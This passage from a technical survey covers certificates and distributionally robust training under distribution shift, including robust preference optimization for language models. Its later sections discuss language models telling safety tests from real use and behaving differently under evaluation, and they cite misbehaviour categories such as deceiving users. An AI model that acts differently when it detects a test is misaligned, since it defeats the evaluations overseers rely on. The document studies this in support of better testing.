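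Formally, let ψ(d) be a concave function that bounds the total variation distance between the randomized versions of two images a distance d apart. The accuracy on the two images then differs by at most ψ(d). Averaging over the cheapest transport plan from P to Q, and using the concavity of ψ, gives a bound for the whole distribution:

accuracy under Q ≥ accuracy under P − ψ(r)

For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues measure distance in powers of two, so doubling the red in an image is a distance of 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, ψ(r) is erf(r/(2√2·s)). If s is 1, doubling the red in one image out of ten lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and doubling it in every image lowers accuracy by at most 38. More noise lowers ψ(r), but it also makes the images harder to recognize even without a colour shift.

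A network with 110 layers was certified on CIFAR-10 against shifts in colour, in hue, and in brightness and saturation. Computing a certificate took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples. In one version, the model keeps a single colour channel chosen at random. Rescaling the channels then doesn't change the network's input, so its certified accuracy is 87.1% for colour shifts of any size.

This guarantee applies to only one kind of change. The distance between two images is infinite if the chosen transformation cannot turn one into the other, so a new object or a shadow across half of the picture puts Q outside every colour-shift ball, whatever its radius. Kumar and colleagues say such predefined distances may not suit more complicated changes, and they leave weather and user preferences to future work.

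### Certificates published since 2025

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) uses the Lipschitz bound, with the constant taken from network verifiers, which are programs that prove limits on how much a network's output can change. The result is valid for any network for which a verifier returns a finite constant, but how useful it is depends on how tight that constant is, and the known bounds for transformers are enormous. The theorem also assumes that the correct label for a given input stays the same, and it takes the radius as given.

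Termehchi and colleagues study recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. They fit a linear system to the network's internal states and calculate how much a disturbance in the inputs can be amplified in the output. This method suits time series, where successive data points are not independent, but the result depends on how well the linear system approximates the network.

Liu and colleagues' paper on robust overfitting combines a Wasserstein ball, to account for attacks, with a KL ball, to account for sampling error. The guarantee holds for all models at once and needs no smoothness, but it requires more examples than the number of small balls needed to cover the space of possible data. They argue that this number is manageable because real images vary along relatively few dimensions, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But dividing each of 26 dimensions into only five intervals gives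 more than 10¹⁸ cells, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) derives a Wasserstein bound for in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The bound relates robustness to the model's capacity and the number of examples, which may explain why larger models sometimes resist interference better. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies performance on perturbed versions of familiar inputs. A model passes on an example if its margin in favour of the right answer exceeds the expected effect of the perturbations plus a statistical allowance. The guarantee then holds for all but a stated fraction of the perturbed versions.

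Other certificates for language models do not use a ball of distributions. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error of models that assess the output of other models. Its guarantee covers sampling error tightly but does not cover distribution shift. It applies to one combination of text generator, sampling settings, system prompt and distribution of user prompts. If any of these changes, the developers have to label a new sample and recompute the certificate.

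### Reading a certificate backwards

A developer can start from a requirement and compute the largest radius at which the bound still meets it, instead of choosing a radius and computing the bound. Engineers call this largest radius the stability radius. The idea dates from the early 1960s and became popular in control theory in the 1980s as a measure of how much a system can change before it becomes unstable.

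Suppose that users of the classifier with a 10% error rate can accept an error rate of at most 15%. Solving Weber and colleagues' bound for r then gives a Hellinger radius of about 0.054. By the novel-share formula, the shift reaches that radius when about 0.6% of the material is new. The true error rate would then be at most 10.5%, and it would take a novel share of 5.6% to reach 15%. The certificate therefore covers only about a tenth of the new material that the classifier could tolerate.

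Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define stability as the size of the smallest shift, measured in KL divergence, that raises the average loss above a chosen limit. They argue that engineers can name a tolerable loss more easily than a plausible radius. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also describes such measures as easier to interpret. For the classifier, the stability is 0.15·log(0.15/0.10) + 0.85·log(0.85/0.90), or about 0.012.

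In one of their examples, an analyst in 2015 trains two models to predict healthcare use. The models perform almost equally well on other data from 2015, but their accuracy diverges sharply in later years. Stability is meant to reveal such differences in advance, but it is hard to estimate for high limits. If costs resemble a gamma distribution, the estimation error shrinks like 1/√n for limits up to twice the average cost. At four times the average, it shrinks like n^(−1/4), the fastest rate any estimator can achieve, so reducing the error tenfold takes ten thousand times as much data.

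*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) puts the same idea on a scale from 0 to 1. The s-value is exp(−D), where D is the smallest KL divergence that brings a statistic to zero, so values near 1 mean that a tiny shift is enough. The paper computes it for the regression slope in four well-known small datasets that have the same slope and the same p-value. The s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0, so results with equal statistical significance can differ greatly in their sensitivity to shift. A variant allows only one chosen variable to shift, which helps find the source of the instability.

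Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a warning. For the classifier, the statistic is the error rate minus 15%, and its s-value is 0.988. With a 10% error rate, the limit would have to rise from 15% to 50% before s fell to 0.6, so their threshold is of little use for performance requirements of this kind. If the classifier made no errors under P, s would be 0, the most stable value possible, because the KL divergence rules out shifts to cases that have zero probability under P.

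Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, allow the adversary both to move data points and to reweight them. Two parameters set the penalty on each kind of change, and an infinite penalty on movement recovers the measures based on reweighting alone. They evaluated logistic regression and small neural networks on income, health insurance and Covid-19 mortality data. Networks trained on altered inputs were more stable when the penalty on movement was low, and networks trained to emphasize their worst examples were more stable when the penalty on reweighting was low. A model's stability score therefore depends on which kind of shift the evaluator expects.

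The method can also vary one feature at a time. On the income data, an indicator for American Indian respondents was among the features to which both models were most sensitive. The network's accuracy was 82% overall but 72% for the racial group on which it did worst. Training against changes in that one indicator markedly improved the worst-group accuracy.

For neural networks, Blanchet and colleagues use gradient ascent to search for the smallest harmful change. If the search misses a smaller change, the reported stability is too high, so the result is an estimate rather than a certificate, which would never overstate stability.

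### The distance to a real deployment

Reading a certificate backwards gives a radius, so there is no need to choose one, but we then need to know whether Q lies within it. Weber and colleagues concede that the Hellinger distance is generally difficult to estimate from data, and call the problem largely open. A short formula gives the distance if only the class frequencies change, but if the inputs change, it would have to be estimated from samples of images or text, so the certificate cannot be fully checked.

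The distance between distributions is sometimes known. Kumar and colleagues consider images altered slightly to make networks trained on them fail on ordinary images. Unlike shifts in deployment, these alterations are capped in size, which limits how far apart the altered and ordinary distributions can be. Accuracy on altered images therefore gives a proved lower limit on accuracy on ordinary ones.

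Namkoong and colleagues work with the distribution of costs instead of situations. A new situation then poses no problem for the KL divergence if its cost is within the range already seen. But calculating the divergence between two cost distributions requires observing the costs in deployment, and anyone who has those can compute the average cost directly.

A different approach tests only the properties of Q that a proof needs. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) describes an algorithm that compares moments of the new inputs, such as their averages and variances, with those of a reference distribution. If they match, the algorithm can bound how often new inputs fall outside the region where its approximation of the network is accurate. The test replaces an assumption about Q but requires a sample from deployment.

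To rule out a novel share of 0.6% with 95% confidence, a developer would have to inspect about 520 deployment cases and find nothing new in any of them. This would still not exclude a change in the frequency of familiar cases. If the developer also recorded whether the classifier was right in each case, the measured error rate would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell 10% from 15% without a certificate.

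## Experiments that train with DRO and test on shifted data

DRO can also be used to train a model, by minimizing its worst-case risk over the ball. Such a model should perform better on shifted data than an ordinarily trained one, but experiments differ in how well they test this. If the test shift comes from the same ball used in training, an improvement mainly shows that the optimization worked. A shift that arises independently, such as testing on data from another state, is a harder test.

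### Why reweighting can leave a classifier unchanged

In some cases, DRO returns the same classifier as ordinary training. Hu, Niu and colleagues proved this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) for f-divergence balls and the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The adversary increases this loss by shifting weight from right answers to wrong ones. Because f is convex, the adversary increases the loss most by giving all the wrong answers the same weight. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the classifier's ordinary error rate and rises with it until it reaches 100%, so the reweighting doesn't change how classifiers rank.

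Suppose a minority group makes up 10% of the data, and classifier A is wrong on all of its members and right on everyone else. Classifier B is wrong on 12% of cases in every group. In a KL ball of radius 0.5, the worst-case error is 49.5% for A and 53% for B. DRO therefore prefers A, as ordinary training does, even though A is wrong on the whole minority. If the adversary could change only the sizes of the groups, the same radius would let the minority grow to 49.5% of the data, which would raise A's error to 49.5% and leave B's at 12%.

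Because the 0–1 loss is hard to optimize, developers usually train on a smoother substitute, such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues show that DRO with common substitutes still leads to the best classifier for P when data is unlimited and the classifier can take any form. With limited data and two classes, a DRO solution also satisfies the first-order conditions of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. The resulting classifier may differ from the ordinary one, but it is more sensitive to outliers and does not necessarily make fewer errors after a shift.

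These results apply only to classification with freely reweighted data. In regression, the training loss is usually also the loss that matters in use, so a steeper loss can give real robustness. The argument does not apply to Wasserstein balls either, because the worst case there also depends on how far the data lie from the classifier's errors.

Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a KL radius of 0.5. They compared ordinary training, plain DRO and a grouped version in which the adversary can change only the proportions of classes or subcategories. The table shows four of the twelve comparisons. Each cell gives the ordinary error, followed by the worst-case error when group proportions change.

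| Data and groups | Ordinary training | Plain DRO | Grouped DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, by class | 15.3%, 30.4% | 15.4%, 30.4% | 18.7%, 19.1% |
| Satellite images, by class | 25.2%, 39.5% | 30.8%, 47.9% | 32.2%, 39.6% |
| Handwritten digits, by subcategory | 13.3%, 22.6% | 13.7%, 23.2% | 17.3%, 19.9% |
| Letters, by subcategory | 17.5%, 52.1% | 28.0%, 60.1% | 34.2%, 43.0% |

Plain DRO had a higher worst-case error than ordinary training in nine of the twelve comparisons. Grouped DRO had a lower worst-case error than ordinary training in eleven, but it usually made more errors on unshifted data. The same groups, divergence and radius defined both the training objective and the test, so the improvement is not evidence about any other kind of shift.

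### Group DRO in networks that fit their training data

Large neural networks raise a further problem, because they can fit every training example. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) applied group DRO to three tasks in which a misleading feature usually predicts the label. The tasks used the bird pictures with land and water backgrounds, celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender, and sentence pairs in which negation is correlated with contradiction.

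Group DRO alone failed in these networks. A network that fits every training picture, including all 56 of waterbirds on land, has zero loss on every group. Group DRO then has no loss left to reduce, even if the network has memorized those 56 pictures and fails on new ones. Group DRO worked when Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on the size of the weights or stopped training early. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points, while average accuracy remained high.

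A linear model with more parameters than training examples shows why reweighting loses its effect. Suppose gradient descent starts with all parameters at zero and reduces a weighted squared error. Each step adds a multiple of every training input to the parameters, so the parameters are always a linear combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every label exactly. Changing the weights changes how quickly training reaches that solution, but not the solution itself.

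Zhai and co-workers proved in 2022 that a broad class of reweighting methods, including group DRO, behaves similarly in very wide networks. They also showed that a weak penalty does not help if the network can still fit its training data almost perfectly. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents an exact fit, so some training error remains, and the weights determine where it falls.

Sagawa and colleagues evaluate their model on the same groups named in training, so they test shifts in the proportions of those groups. This is reasonable for a developer who knows which groups matter, but it cannot show how the model would perform on an unlabelled group.

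### Shifts between states, cities and years

Some experiments use shifts that occur in real data about people and places, instead of shifts that researchers construct from a ball of distributions. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations, using US census records and data on taxi trips and traffic accidents. An expanded version appeared in *Management Science* in 2026, and Li and colleagues cite it as a benchmark of DRO methods. It covers 45 methods on 172 pairs of training and test distributions, and finds that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones.

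The kind of shift helps explain this result. Liu and colleagues distinguish a change in the inputs, such as a larger share of older people, from a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, such as lower pay for the same job. They estimated how much each contributed to the drop in accuracy of XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Share due to a changed relationship |
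|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

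Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift artificially because changes in the inputs rarely dominated the natural shifts. In at least 80% of the 169 training-test pairs where performance dropped by more than 8 points, the main cause was a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

Such a change can make good performance in both places impossible. Suppose that, among people with identical records, 70% earn more than $50,000 in one place and 30% do in another. A model must make the same prediction for all of them, so it will be wrong for 30% of them in one place and 70% in the other. DRO can find a compromise, but it cannot recover the missing information that distinguishes the two places.

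For the move from California to Puerto Rico, that information included language. When Liu and colleagues added a record of each person's English ability, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, and the drop in accuracy between the two places shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. They present this as an illustration rather than a rigorous test, and their search for the cause used 4,000 records from the deployment setting. The result still suggests that, for some shifts, choosing better data helps far more than improving the ball of distributions used in DRO.

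Namkoong, a co-author of the benchmark, reports an analysis of 10,000 DRO models in the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*. The type of model, such as tree or linear, mattered most. The effect of the ambiguity set was inconsistent between predicting income and predicting health coverage. DRO was unreliable even when judged by accuracy in the worst state, the measure closest to its objective.

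However, tree-based models do not always have the advantage. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods on five datasets without giving them group labels. On bank data, an ordinary neural network scored 42.0 on the worst group, while the tree-based XGBoost scored 33.9. Averaged over the five datasets, the worst-group score was 44.7 for the neural network, 46.0 for XGBoost and 47.5 for TabICL, a model pretrained for tabular data. Their mean scores were between 72 and 74, so changing the type of ordinary model did little to close the gap between mean and worst-group scores.

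Ordinary models also do well in other comparisons. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which covers 15 tasks in areas such as finance, education and healthcare, finds that robust methods can reduce the drop in accuracy but lose accuracy on the training distribution. A robust model can therefore have a smaller drop and still be less accurate after the shift, for example if it falls from 80% to 75% while an ordinary model falls from 85% to 76%. In *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data*, Gardner finds that simple standard models with low error on the training distribution are among the most robust.

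Duchi and Namkoong (2018), by contrast, report that DRO often improved results on real tasks, including generalization to subpopulations that were unknown during training. Namkoong's talk describes work by Hashimoto and co-workers on an auto-complete service, where poorly served users may leave and so become rarer in later training data. DRO kept the minority's share under control and made performance more even over time. In both cases, the mix of the population was expected to change, which these balls describe well. DRO does worse on the benchmarks because many shifts between places also change how outcomes depend on the recorded inputs.

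### Language models trained on preferences

Robust training has recently spread to language models, where the ball may surround prompts, human preferences or a learned reward. Many of these methods modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, without a separate reward model. In 2025, Xu and co-workers introduced versions of DPO with a KL or a Wasserstein ball around the whole preference distribution. Each version uses a single radius to account for new prompts, new groups of users and changed preferences together.

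*TPO* replaces this ball with three separate sets, each with its own radius. One changes the proportions of user groups, another moves the embeddings of prompts, and the third changes which response people prefer. The last set shows what robustness means in this setting. Let m be the margin by which the model favours the preferred response, relative to a reference model. The DPO loss on that pair is log(1 + e^(−m)), and reversing the label raises the loss by exactly m. If the adversary may reverse the label with probability up to ρ, the loss becomes:

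worst-case loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + ρ·max(m, 0)

Ordinary DPO can always reduce its loss on the pair by making m larger. The robust loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ). For ρ = 0.1, this is about 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% probability that the label is right. The ball thus keeps the model from becoming too confident in any one judgement, which helps if some labels are wrong.

*TPO* roughly matched or outperformed ordinary DPO and earlier robust versions under several kinds of shift. Its theorem covers how much data is needed to learn the robust solution for radii already chosen. The error shrinks like n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the smallest group, so halving the error takes sixteen times as much data from that group. The uncertainty sets also keep the response pairs for each prompt as they were in training, although the deployed model writes its own responses.

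*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) considers training in which the model itself generates the responses that people compare. The ball is centered on the probability that people prefer one response to another, and its radius is the largest error allowed in that probability for any comparison. The worst case again adds a penalty on strong preferences. But the radius must be smaller than the lowest probability of either response in any comparison, so that every probability in the ball stays between 0 and 1. If people choose one response 99% of the time in some comparison, the radius must be below one percentage point for every comparison. The set therefore cannot include a case in which annotators agree almost unanimously and are wrong. The distribution of prompts also stays fixed.

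Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put the ball around the reward model that RLHF uses. They let the average reward for each response differ from the learned score, as long as the absolute differences for a prompt add up to at most δ. They then minimize the worst-case regret instead of maximizing the worst-case reward. Regret is how much less reward the chosen policy earns than the best policy for the same rewards.

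Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with learned scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ is 1. Standard DRO splits its probability equally between the first two, because the adversary would put its whole budget on whichever response was more likely. The regret method also hedges, but it chooses the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4 because the first has the higher score. As δ grows, the regret method approaches a policy that chooses all responses with equal probability.

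Wang and colleagues tested the method with a "gold" reward model, which stands in for true human preferences and which the training process did not optimize. Their best version adjusts δ during training based on how far the policy has drifted from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached on held-out prompts. PPO and GRPO are common reinforcement-learning methods.

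| Training method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| Robust regret, with δ adjusted during training | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 |

The test is meaningful because the gold rewards did not come from the ball. Standard DRO did worse than both ordinary methods, so the gain came from changing the objective as well as from using a ball. But the comparison uses each method's peak, and a developer without a gold reward would not know when training had reached its peak.

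The result also does not show that the gold reward lay inside the ball. If the learned score is wrong by 0.1 on each of a thousand possible responses, the errors add up to 100, and a language model has vastly more possible responses. The ball also excludes any single average error larger than δ, such as the rare but enormous errors in the theorem by Kwa and colleagues. Wang and colleagues assume that prompts have the same distribution in training and deployment, so their experiment tests robustness to errors in the reward but not to a shift in the prompts.

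### Tested shifts and the rest of the ball

An experiment measures risk only on the distributions chosen for testing. If one of these lies in the ball, its measured risk is a lower bound on the worst-case risk. Good results on fifty states do not rule out much higher risk on another distribution at the same distance from the training distribution.

The worst case can also be a poor model of the shifts that occur. In Namkoong's analysis, the worst-case distribution for a model trained on California data did not match the real data from other states. Training tree-based models on the worst-case distribution from a KL ball improved accuracy in the worst of 50 states, but greatly reduced overall accuracy because it fitted the models to a distribution that none of the states had.

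A good result inside the ambiguity set may not carry over to distributions outside it. For example, in a test by Jo and colleagues, group DRO did badly on blond men with glasses, where the shift changed the group itself and not only its share of the data.

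## How large the shifts between training and use are

A certificate applies to a deployment only if its radius is at least the distance from P to Q. Nobody has measured that distance exactly for a large AI system, because both distributions cover an enormous number of possible inputs. Researchers have instead compared samples from the two, which gives similarity scores and, in some cases, a proven lower bound on the distance.

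### Prompts from other months, users and places

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used real prompts from WildChat, a public dataset whose creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to release the conversations. Seegmiller and Preum divided the English prompts in three ways: into twelve successive periods, which they call months; into eight groups of users, based on when people first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day; and into nine regions, such as California, Paris and Tokyo. This gave 192 settings, each with one set of prompts for training and a different set for deployment.

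The experiment used 81 models, made by fine-tuning three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets. GPT-4o compared each model with an "oracle", a copy of the same base model trained on prompts from the deployment month, group or region, and judged which of the two answered 100 deployment prompts better.

Seegmiller and Preum measured the shift itself with MAUVE, a score computed by embedding every prompt, clustering the embeddings, and using KL divergences to compare how often each cluster occurs in the two samples. A score of 1 means no shift, and a score near 0 means almost no overlap.

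| Difference between training and deployment | Settings | Average MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |
| None (random split) | 72 | 0.96 | – | – |

For shifts over time, the overlap shrank and the losses grew as the gap between training and deployment lengthened. Across the three kinds of shift, however, the MAUVE score of overlap predicts the harm poorly. User groups had the most overlap, yet models trained on the wrong group lost almost as often as models trained on the wrong region. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of comparisons on prompts from California, with a MAUVE score of 0.54. Shifts over time had the same average score but a loss rate of only 44%.

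The experiment's design probably explains some of this. An oracle for month 5 trains on months 0 to 5, so it shares much of its data with a model trained on months 0 to 2. For groups and regions, the two training sets come from different people. The oracle may also have seen near-copies of the test prompts, because heavy users often send the same template with small changes.

The loss rates depend on an AI judge's preferences and may not carry over to the largest models, which learn from much broader data than 5,000 or 10,000 prompts from one group. The distances depend on the embedding, which here comes from the fine-tuned models. Other measures put the three kinds of shift in the same order but give different sizes. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model trained on one set predicts the prompts in another, is even slightly lower for the shift between user groups than for a random split.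 Language may account for part of the regional distance, since one of the sample prompts from Paris is in French despite the restriction to English. No published certificate uses a MAUVE score as its radius.

### Changes that a comparison of inputs misses

MAUVE compares only the prompts, so it cannot detect a shift that changes only which answers are right. For example, "Who is the prime minister?" has the same embedding before and after an election, even if the correct answer has changed.

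In tabular data, changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes are more common than changes in the inputs. They caused most of the large drops in accuracy in WhyShift, a benchmark of census, taxi and accident records by Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the machine-learning literature's focus on changes in the inputs. If everyone in two places has an identical record, but 70% earn more than $50,000 in one place and 30% do in the other, the distance between the inputs is zero. The total variation distance between the joint distributions of records and incomes is 0.4.

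A drop in accuracy gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between two distributions, because that distance is at least the change in the probability of any event, including the event that the model is wrong. When a model of traffic accidents was moved from California to Oregon, its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the two states' data is at least 0.216. The true distance could be much larger, since a model that happened to be equally accurate in both states would give a lower bound of zero however much the data differed.

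### How a classifier gives a floor for the radius

A classifier trained or prompted to tell samples of P from samples of Q gives a better lower bound on the total variation distance between P and Q. If it flags 60% of samples from P and 25% of those from Q, the distance is at least 0.35, the difference between the two rates.

Researchers usually report a different number, the AUC. This is the probability that the classifier gives a random sample from P a higher score than a random sample from Q, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Let a be the AUC and t the total variation distance. The floor follows in four steps:

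1. Choose a threshold and flag every sample that scores above it. Let y be the flagged share of P and x the flagged share of Q. Then y − x ≤ t, whatever the threshold.
2. Lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest traces a curve of y against x. The area under this curve is a.
3. The curve can never rise above the line y = x + t, or above y = 1. These two limits cut off a triangle in the top left corner of the unit square with two sides of length 1 − t, so a ≤ 1 − (1 − t)²/2.
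4. Solving for t gives:

total variation ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − a))

The lower bound on total variation is 0 at an AUC of 0.5 and rises to 1 at an AUC of 1. It holds for any classifier, but a poor classifier gives a low bound even when the distributions are far apart. If the best possible classifier has AUC a, total variation is also at most 2a − 1, but nobody can check that a given classifier is the best possible.

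The formula also applies when a judge sees one sample of each kind and has to say which is which. The best strategy is to rank the two samples by their density ratio, so no judge's expected accuracy can exceed the best classifier's AUC.

### Language models that recognize tests

Developers judge the safety of a language model partly from tests in invented situations. If a guarantee is based on those tests, the distribution of test situations is P, the centre of the ball, and the distribution of real use is Q. Language models can often tell tests from real use, and their success rate gives a lower bound on the distance between P and Q.

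In 2025, Needham and co-workers tested how well nine models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.42 between the two. On agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions with tools, the AUC was as high as 0.95, which implies a distance of at least 0.68. These lower bounds apply to the transcripts the researchers collected, and a different selection of tests or conversations could give different ones.

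*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the collection with recent safety tests and coding sessions. Across 12 models, the AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, so the highest floor on the shift is 0.53. In each of the three commercial families tested, the newest model scored highest. The floor can therefore rise from one year to the next because newer models are better detectors, even if tests have not become less like real use.

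Some of the distance between test and deployment transcripts in this collection also comes from how the researchers assembled it. Short chats make up 76% of the test transcripts and 56% of the deployment transcripts. That difference alone means the total variation distance is at least 0.20, and a rule that labelled every short chat a test and everything else deployment would reach an AUC of 0.60. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also found that which model wrote a deployment transcript explained 11% of the variance in how test-like it seemed. They note that their public sources are unlikely to match any company's traffic.

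Asking a model whether a transcript is a test may make it more likely to identify the transcript as one. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, avoided asking by using the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B. They took the average difference between its activations for "yes" and "no" answers about being in a test, then scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed in that direction. This method reached an AUC of 0.816, with a floor of 0.39, while a classifier based on prompt length reached 0.584.

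### Tests against real traffic

OpenAI has compared tests with its own traffic, so one side of the comparison is real use instead of an assembled collection. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts and asked whether each came from production or a test. It labelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each category of traditional test, which ranged from competition mathematics to coding and scheming. GPT-5.2 had also produced all the transcripts, so a different model's writing style cannot explain the gap.

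The total variation distance between any of these categories and the sampled traffic is therefore at least 0.989 − 0.054, or about 0.935. The same two percentages give lower bounds for other distances, because grouping outcomes into "flagged" and "not flagged" cannot increase an f-divergence. At least 94.6% of real conversations were not flagged, compared with at most 1.1% of tests, so some outcomes are at least 86 times as likely in use as in testing. The table treats the percentages as exact and applies the lower bounds to a system that fails once in a million tests.

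| Ball around the tests | Smallest radius that could reach real use | Worst-case failure rate at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.935 | 93.5% |
| KL | 4.06 | 34% |
| Chi-squared | 80 | 0.9% |
| Capped density ratio | 86 | 0.009% |

The 86 in the last row is only the smallest cap consistent with the data, so a larger one may be needed. If real use contains anything the tests could never produce, no cap is large enough, and the KL and chi-squared distances are also infinite.

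A model can behave just as well in use even when the distance is large. GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, and a change of format may do no harm. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to separate tests from real usage, but that the effects on behaviour have been only modest so far. That finding does not improve the certificate, which has to cover the worst distribution at the same distance.

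### What models say about being tested

Some developers track how often a model states, unprompted, that it is in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports similar rates for safety tests and deployment prompts, except on tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Similar rates are consistent with no shift between the tests and real use, but they don't limit how large the shift could be.

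Counting how often a model mentions being tested can greatly understate the shift between testing and use, as data from Williams and colleagues show. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested for alignment in 0.018% of production conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from the two groups of alignment tests. The largest difference between these rates gives a lower bound of 0.27 on total variation, while asking the model directly about the same tests gave a lower bound of about 0.935.

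The same caution applies to improvements. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a tool in which one model tests another by playing out scenarios, added a filter for implausible behaviour and more realistic instructions. Together these reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic aimed to reduce awareness that the models stated, and had no concrete evidence of the effect on unstated awareness.

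In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested Petri's scenarios more directly. They showed a model one test transcript and one WildChat conversation and asked which was more realistic. They then added a step in which the model under test criticizes each move of the scenario before it happens and picks the most realistic version.

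| Model | Test judged more realistic | Total variation at least | After refinement | Total variation at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 0.55 | 26% | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 0.80 | 7% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0.86 | 6% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 0.47 | 23% | 0.32 |

The lower floors do not prove that the tests came closer to real use by the same amount. Copies of the same model guided the refinement and judged realism at the end, so the lower floors may partly reflect unrealistic features that this model fails to detect. The comparison also used only 20 WildChat conversations, and many of the scenarios involve long tasks with tools, which are rare in ordinary chats from 2023 and 2024.

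For coding tasks, Ahlqvist and colleagues also placed the models inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, with its usual instructions and tools. The share of tests judged more realistic rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6. For the four other models it stayed at 3% or less, which keeps total variation above 0.75.

Refining the scenarios moved them away from the behaviour they were meant to test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates clues in the simulated environment, which better simulation can remove, from clues in the task itself. The task clues may be unavoidable, since many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in use.

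### Shifts from one deployment to the next

A test can come much closer to real use if it starts from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took the openings of conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled at most 14% of these simulated conversations as tests, which is within 2.6 times its rate for real traffic. This lowers the detector's floor on the size of the shift from 0.935 to below 0.09.

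They also used the method to isolate the effect of new prompts. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from the GPT-5.2 deployment and from its own deployment, and compared how often it misbehaved in 20 categories, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tools. The largest difference in any category was a factor of about 2.5.

For a system that rarely fails, the factor by which an outcome becomes more likely matters far more than total variation. If failures rise from 10 to 25 per 100,000 replies, some outcomes have become at least 2.5 times as likely, but the increase shows only that total variation is at least 0.00015. A density-ratio cap of 2.5 would have covered the rise in failures in these categories, but it might not cover the rise in others or even the whole shift in the prompts.

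Older prompts were slightly less useful for forecasting misbehaviour. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI traffic.

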